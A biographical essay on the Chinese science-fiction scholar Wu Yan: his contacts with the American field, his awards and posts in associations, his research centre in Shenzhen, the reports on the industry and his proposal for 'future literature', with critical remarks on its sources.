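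The book won the Nebula and Galaxy awards, according to *SUSTech scholars participate in 81st Worldcon* (Cremin, 2023), a news item from Wu's own university. The Nebula must be the Chinese Nebula, which the World Chinese Science Fiction Association launched in 2010. Wu led the association until 2017, so his former colleagues may have helped decide the award. In October 2023, Science Fiction Studies, which Wang Yiping counts among the field's flagship journals, published Duan Shaoming's five-page review, *Er Shi Shi Ji Zhong Guo Ke Huan Xiao Shuo Shi* (2023).

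### American writers in Shanghai, and what followed

In July 1983, three months before the campaign against spiritual pollution began, a group of American science-fiction people visited Shanghai. They included the novelists Frederik Pohl and Roger Zelazny, Charles N. Brown of the trade magazine *Locus*, and Elizabeth Anne Hull, whom Wu remembers as president of the SFRA that year. Ye Yonglie welcomed them, and Wu, then a student, went along to listen. He recalled in *SFRA Review* that he had associated the genre with the French, Russians and British, and that the number of American writers astonished him.

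Nearly all of Wu's later work abroad grew out of this meeting. Hull invited him to the 1994 SFRA conference in Arlington Heights, and he attended again in 2001 in Schenectady, New York. Brown often asked him to write for *Locus*. In 2007 Wu hosted a Sino-American science-fiction summit at BNU. The guests included Hull and the novelist David Brin, and the Chinese writers included Wu's former students Xing He and Yang Peng. The Americans thought China resembled the United States in the 1930s and 1940s, the "Golden Age" of American science fiction. Brin later put Wu in touch with Sherryl Vint, a scholar at the University of California, Riverside.

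Wu edited the 2013 special issue of Science Fiction Studies with Veronica Hollinger, one of the journal's editors. He wanted to draw the attention of readers around the world to Chinese science fiction and encourage English-speaking scholars to study it. Han Song and Liu Cixin wrote about their own careers, and the scholars covered subjects from the earliest Chinese science-fiction stories to translation and film. Wu said he did not agree with every argument in the issue but had corrected only factual errors.

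He regretted that the issue had no essay on the Mao years, which left a gap in the overview he had planned. But it was well timed, coming out two years before Liu Cixin won the Hugo Award, one of the genre's best-known international prizes, and made Chinese science fiction much more famous. Jiang called the issue the most important collective appearance of Chinese science-fiction research in the world up to that point.

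In December 2016 Wu brought foreign scholars to BNU for a two-day conference on utopian and science-fiction literature, marking five hundred years since Thomas More's *Utopia*. He found many of his guests in the SFRA's membership directory. They came from the United States, Canada, Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China.

### The Clareson Award

The SFRA gave Wu its Thomas D. Clareson Award for Distinguished Service on 30 June 2020. Edwards (2020), in *Humanities Professor wins Thomas D. Clareson Award*, says Wu was the first Chinese scholar to receive it. Edwards also wrongly describes it as a prize for science-fiction writing. The SFRA gives it for work such as teaching, editing, organising and mentoring.

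The committee cited his courses and degree programmes, his books of theory, the special issue, the Beijing conference, his hospitality to foreign scholars, and his help to younger writers and academics. It concluded that nobody had done more to promote international science-fiction scholarship.

Two of the three committee members had worked with Wu. Hollinger was his co-editor, and Vint had lectured in China at his invitation in 2019. Wu thanked both in his acceptance speech. They had seen his service to scholars abroad for themselves and were well placed to judge it, but their praise is not an outsider's assessment.

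Wu most likely received the award in 2020 for his service in 2019. SFRA Review printed the citation under the year 2019, and the association published it in a section headed "2019–2020 SFRA Awards". Wu thanked the association for giving him the award "in 2020", Edwards describes the online ceremony as the one for 2020, and Wu's biography in Liberati and Wu also uses that year.

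## Leading organisations and starting again in Shenzhen

The Clareson Award is a prize for service, and much of Wu's service in China was in associations. In 2009 Yang described him as a leader without a title, which was almost true. Outside his university jobs, Wu's only post was deputy head of the science-literature committee of the China Science Writers' Association, apparently the committee that his former student Xing He now chairs. Wu gained other titles soon afterwards.

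### Two associations

Wu was president of the World Chinese Science Fiction Association from 2010 to 2017. The association brings together people who write and study science fiction in Chinese, and it is best known for the Chinese Nebula, a prize it launched in 2010. Wu's biographies do not describe what he did as president, so it is hard to tell how much he contributed to the prize's success. The prize continued after his presidency and had reached its fifteenth round by 2024. The novelist Chen Qiufan was the association's president when the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026) interviewed him at a symposium in Moscow that November.

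According to his SUSTech faculty page, Wu became a vice-chair of the China Science Writers' Association in 2017. This much larger and more official body supports popular-science writers, runs conferences and trains newcomers. Zhang Yingxian (2025), in the popular-science newspaper *Kepu Shibao*, puts its membership at 4,580 people and 37 organisations. The association dates from 1979, and in the autumn of 1983 it held the meetings at which senior figures condemned science fiction. The critics had attacked Wu himself when he was a schoolboy.

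The association still puts popular science first. At its congress in December 2020, a leader of the China Association for Science and Technology, the official national organisation for scientists, asked it to strengthen ideological guidance and to promote science as a value throughout society. He mentioned science fiction only alongside popular science, as a field that needed new talent. *Kepu Shibao* (2020) reported that the congress re-elected Wu as one of eleven vice-chairs. Chen Qiufan was another, and the science-fiction novelist Wang Jinkang joined the supervisory board, so science fiction was well represented. But a separate executive vice-chair and a secretary-general ran the association, and Wu's post may have been largely honorary.

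Wu has probably stepped down as vice-chair, though only a full list of the new vice-chairs would confirm this. He signed his memorial essay for Jin Tao as vice-chair in early 2024. In March 2025 the association elected a new council under Wang Chunfa, a former director of the National Museum of China. The new terms run until March 2030, according to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences profile of the palaeontologist Wang Xiaolin, who is one of the vice-chairs. Press reports on Wu from 2025 and 2026 identify him by other posts, and one of them gives the title of vice-chair to Chen Ling but not to Wu.

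Wu was also vice-chair of the science-fiction committee of the China Writers' Association, the national organisation for literary authors, according to his biography in Liberati and Wu. By 2022, he therefore held positions in both camps that had fought over the genre in his youth.

### Leaving Beijing

Wu told Liberati that the Chinese government began to support science fiction directly in 2017, for instance by organising an annual convention, after the success of *The Three-Body Problem* had changed official opinion. Blair (2017), in *The force behind an ascending star*, described a 10-billion-yuan theme park about to open in Guiyang and plans for a 12-billion-yuan "science fiction city" in Chengdu.

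Blair, writing in *China Daily* that December, already calls Wu a professor at SUSTech. The interview with Liberati dates the move to 2007, but this must be a mistake, because Wu was still teaching at BNU in 2009.

In his speech to the SFRA, Wu mentioned the move in one sentence and gave no reason for it. He came closest to explaining it in the interview, when Liberati asked how he was establishing science fiction as a field of research. Wu replied that SUSTech was a science and technology university where the humanities were new. At first, people there saw his centre's work as a "side dish" to the main courses, and the centre had trouble finding money. But because it did not belong to an older discipline, it had "complete freedom" to choose its direction. He contrasted this with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where research on science fiction grew out of the history of science and always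 had to relate to it.

Wu was describing Shenzhen five years after he arrived, and he may have hoped for something different when he left Beijing. Still, the freedom he described was what he had lacked in Beijing, where science fiction had depended on a place inside children's literature. The move meant leaving behind his degree track, whose doctoral specialism was only two years old.

Some of the disadvantages seem to have eased. Wu told Liberati that his American and Chinese awards had helped show the university the value of the humanities. His 2024 essay acknowledges support from a humanities research base at SUSTech that the city of Shenzhen recognises as a priority. He signs the essay as a doctoral supervisor, so he could again take doctoral students, though he does not say in which subject.

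### Psychology, futures and fiction

Wu founded the Research Center for Science and Human Imagination the year he arrived. Edwards calls it the first research institution in China to combine psychology, futurology (the study of possible futures) and science-fiction literature. The combination suited Wu, who had trained as a psychologist and had never before had a job that used both psychology and science fiction.

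His best-known recruit was Liu Yang, a physicist born in 1986. Edwards (2019) writes in *Dr. Liu Yang's science fiction journey* that Liu signed up for Wu's science-fiction writing course by accident as a postgraduate at BNU. Liu's research required long computer calculations, and he wrote stories while he waited for the results. One grew out of his work on graphene, and another began as a small program to test some software. He had published two collections and a novel before he joined SUSTech in July 2018.

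As a physicist, Liu would have had little chance of getting into Wu's master's track at BNU, but in Shenzhen he could teach science fiction. In his writing course, students wrote stories to a set task and criticised one another's work. Liu then suggested revisions to suit particular magazines. *Science Fiction World* accepted a story by one of his first students, Wang Zhenzhen, and an anthology of the best Chinese science fiction of 2018 included it. The centre could not keep Liu, who is now a professor at Xi'an University of Technology.

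Wu presented science fiction to engineering students as a kind of design. He told Liberati that he wanted them to ask what humans are capable of, what they have already built, and how they might combine these things into something new. He also had a more philosophical argument for studying the future through stories. Scientists isolate their objects and reason about them in the abstract, whereas events in a story happen in time and depend on the characters' personalities and choices, so the same starting point can lead to many different futures. Something that looks like a flaw to a scientist, such as a person acting unreasonably, may decide the outcome.

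This is a good reason to use fiction alongside forecasts, since forecasters often leave out how people will behave. But it gives no way to tell a likely future from an unlikely one, because a skilled novelist can make almost any outcome seem natural.

By 2023 Wu's team also had a theory of imagination, which Cremin summarises. It divides the imagination into a part that supplies material, a part that makes something new from it and a part that expresses the result. Wu argued that reading science fiction exercises all three, especially in teenagers, because the genre offers rich material, uses many rules for transforming it and expresses the results in several ways. He concluded that teachers should use science fiction to stir imagination and emotion instead of teaching scientific facts to a fixed pattern.

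The last step needs more than a theory, because a book can contain all three parts without strengthening any of them in the reader. Cremin mentions no experiment that measured pupils' imagination before and after. In 2009 Wu was designing studies of what children gain from science fiction, and a result from one of them would be better evidence than the model.

The centre has produced three series of academic books, including Wu's history of the genre, and has worked on the annual report on China's science-fiction industry. Wu and Chen Ling also edited a 347-page yearbook of Chinese science fiction for 2021.

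### A wider audience

In Shenzhen Wu began to work more with the general public. In 2019 the city held the eighth edition of the architecture and urban-planning biennale it shares with Hong Kong, and Wu helped curate a science-fiction part of its "Ascending City" section. He and Chen Yu put together the exhibition *Nine Cities, Ten Thousand Kinds of Futures*, which included work by Sheldon Brown, an artist at the University of California, San Diego.

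The exhibition won a prize, which Wu calls the biennial jury award in his speech in SFRA Review. His biography there uses the same name but adds "the Organizing Committee Award" in brackets. The difference matters a little, because a prize from an independent jury means more than one from the organisers who had invited the curators.

In 2020 Wu launched a course in imagination and scientific innovation for primary and secondary schools. According to the biography, he had recently taught science fiction to more than 10 million pupils "simultaneously" through Xueersi Online, a commercial tutoring platform. The biography cites no source for this number. The lessons took place in the first months of the pandemic, when Chinese pupils were studying at home, so a very large audience is believable, but 10 million children watching the same lesson at once is much harder to believe. The number may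 instead be the total who had access to the lessons or opened at least one of them.

Wu's part in the 2023 World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, is better documented, though mainly by his own university. The convention met in Chengdu that October, its first time in China. Cremin reports that Wu helped the organisers with the programme and other arrangements, gave a keynote speech and took part in several forums. On 20 October he used the latest industry report to forecast the state of the industry in 2030, and the next day he presented the theory of imagination. Chen Faxiang, an assistant at the centre, also gave a keynote. At the closing ceremony the convention's chair, Liang Xiaolan, thanked SUSTech after first mentioning *Science Fiction World* and a Chengdu publishing company, on whose work she said the event's success depended.

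### Counting the industry

Wu's forecast in Chengdu drew on the annual industry report presented by the China Science Fiction Research Center, a national body. His work on the report became one of his main public roles. At the center's annual meeting in March 2025, he explained the findings as head of its academic committee. Zhang Ni (2025), in *探索文化和技术融合,协同AI与人类共创*, quotes the explanation for a small fall in revenue, from 113.3 billion yuan in 2023 to 109 billion in 2024. The fall roughly equalled the box-office takings of one film, *The Wandering Earth 2*, which showed how much a single good work could matter.

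A year later, Chen Ling presented new figures showing a rise of 15.7 per cent, to 126.1 billion yuan (Liu Yating and Zhang Ni, 2026, *中国科幻产业走向"生态出海"*).

| Revenue, billion yuan | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 71.8 | 77.9 |
| Tourism, including exhibitions and stage shows | 24.4 | 27.8 |
| Film and television | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Merchandise | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Reading | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Total | 109.0 | 126.1 |

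Reading, the part of the industry in which Wu has worked for most of his life, brought in about 4 per cent of revenue in 2025, and games more than 60 per cent. Merchandise revenue nearly tripled, and reading revenue grew by almost half in what the article calls steady growth. Both increases look odd. Sales may have risen that fast, but the researchers may also have counted more kinds of product.

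Chen Ling works at the China Research Institute for Science Popularization, which publishes the report, and is also secretary-general of the science writers' association. Wu has tried to separate science fiction from popular science, but popular-science institutions still compile the figures on the science-fiction industry, though they now help to promote it.

### Four weaknesses and "future literature"

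By spring 2026 Wu was the research center's deputy director. Liu and Zhang do not say whether he had given up the academic committee. At that year's China Science Fiction Convention in Beijing, he listed four weaknesses:

- Researchers had long studied the supply of science fiction and paid too little attention to its consumers.
- Writers and producers were not innovative enough, and few had a distinctive style of their own.
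- Nobody had agreed on where the industry ended, or on the size and value of "pan-science fiction", the products loosely connected with the genre.
- Traditional science-fiction storytelling could no longer express how complicated society and human experience had become.

The third point is the most damaging to the reports that Wu had helped to present. If the boundary of the industry is unclear, so is the total, and counting a game with a few spaceships could add billions of yuan. Wu deserves credit for raising the problem himself. The first weakness was already receiving some attention, since a separate report in 2025 had found that people aged 31 to 35 were the most frequent consumers of science-fiction books, films and tourism. The second partly conflicts with his remarks of the year before, when he had praised the originality of Chinese reading, merchandise and tourism, although a sector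 can produce plenty of original work that is mostly not memorable.

Wu's answer to the fourth weakness was "future literature" (*weilai wenxue*). He told Liu and Zhang, who were writing for the *Global Times*, that people tend to think of science fiction as stories about technology. Future literature would deal with changes in society, technology, the age and human beings. His model was the great fiction of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which described industrialisation and the conflicts it caused. He thought that Chinese writers might now have a similar opportunity, and that they should portray the sharp contradictions between what Marxists call the "forces of production" (a society's technology and labour) and the "relations of production" (its system of ownership and work).

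At the same convention, Liu Cixin accepted that science fiction could fall behind its own time. When he wrote the story "The Wandering Earth", people threatened by the dying sun could either flee in spaceships or move the planet. Today, he said, they would have an obvious third choice, to upload their minds to computers. But a science-fiction writer can easily add a missing technology, as the makers of the second *Wandering Earth* film did. Wu's complaint was stronger because it was about the form itself, and the case for a new kind of literature depends on it.

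The genre may not need a new name to do what Wu wants. Future literature seems to be the socially critical tradition he had traced back to Liang Qichao, without the requirement that a story contain science. The new category could attract novelists who dislike the label "science fiction", but Liu and Zhang's account of the proposal gives no example of an existing book that would qualify, so it is hard to tell where the category begins.

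### Guangming Science City

The phrase soon appeared in the name of a research centre in Shenzhen. The centre, for science fiction and future literature, opened in May 2026 in Guangming Science City, a district of laboratories and large scientific facilities, along with an archive of science-fiction publications from around the world. *科幻产业激荡新活力* (*People's Daily*, 2026) does not say who runs the centre or whether Wu chose its name, but he was working in the district at the time, which makes his influence likely.

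The article, published in June, calls him a SUSTech professor. Later that month, Zhou Zhengyang's *Southern Metropolis Daily* report *当深圳科学馆变成星际飞船* (2026) named him as director of the imagination centre. So he still held both of the posts that had brought him to Shenzhen nine years earlier.

Zhou and more than eighty young writers from the city followed him around an exhibition he had curated at the Shenzhen Science and Technology Museum, on fifteen milestones in the history of Chinese science fiction. The exhibition begins with Liang Qichao and covers Lao She's *Cat Country*, Ye Yonglie's book about the boy reporter and a space novel by Zheng Wenguang before reaching Liu Cixin. It ends with recent work from the region around Shenzhen, including *Yunshen*, a play by teachers at SUSTech and Shenzhen University, and Wu's own children's novel, *China Orbit*. A curator with a long career in a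 small field can hardly avoid including his friends' work, but another historian might not have put Wu's novel in the same history as *The Three-Body Problem*.

At a discussion afterwards, the museum's director, Zheng Yongchun, told the young writers that science fiction must have a scientific basis and be logically consistent, or readers will not believe it. Wu called the imagination a universe as large as the one astronomers have discovered. He said that advances in biology and nanotechnology might allow today's teenagers to live for centuries, and asked how they would plan such a life. He told them that after reading about a hundred futures, they would be able to face the hundred and first.

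Wu was thinking about immortality because he was writing a play about it with Chen Yuehong, a cultural adviser to Guangming district who had also taught at SUSTech, and Yin Di, who teaches drama at Shenzhen University. The play, the last part of a science-fiction trilogy, is probably *Absolute Immortality*, which he told the young writers would appear soon. *Yunshen*, which Cremin calls Shenzhen's first original science-fiction play, had already been performed many times. Wu told the *People's Daily* that he had greatly enjoyed his discussions with Chen and Yin, which ranged from the social impact of artificial intelligence to the ethical problems of immortality. The three planned to stage their work in Guangming before the end of 2026.
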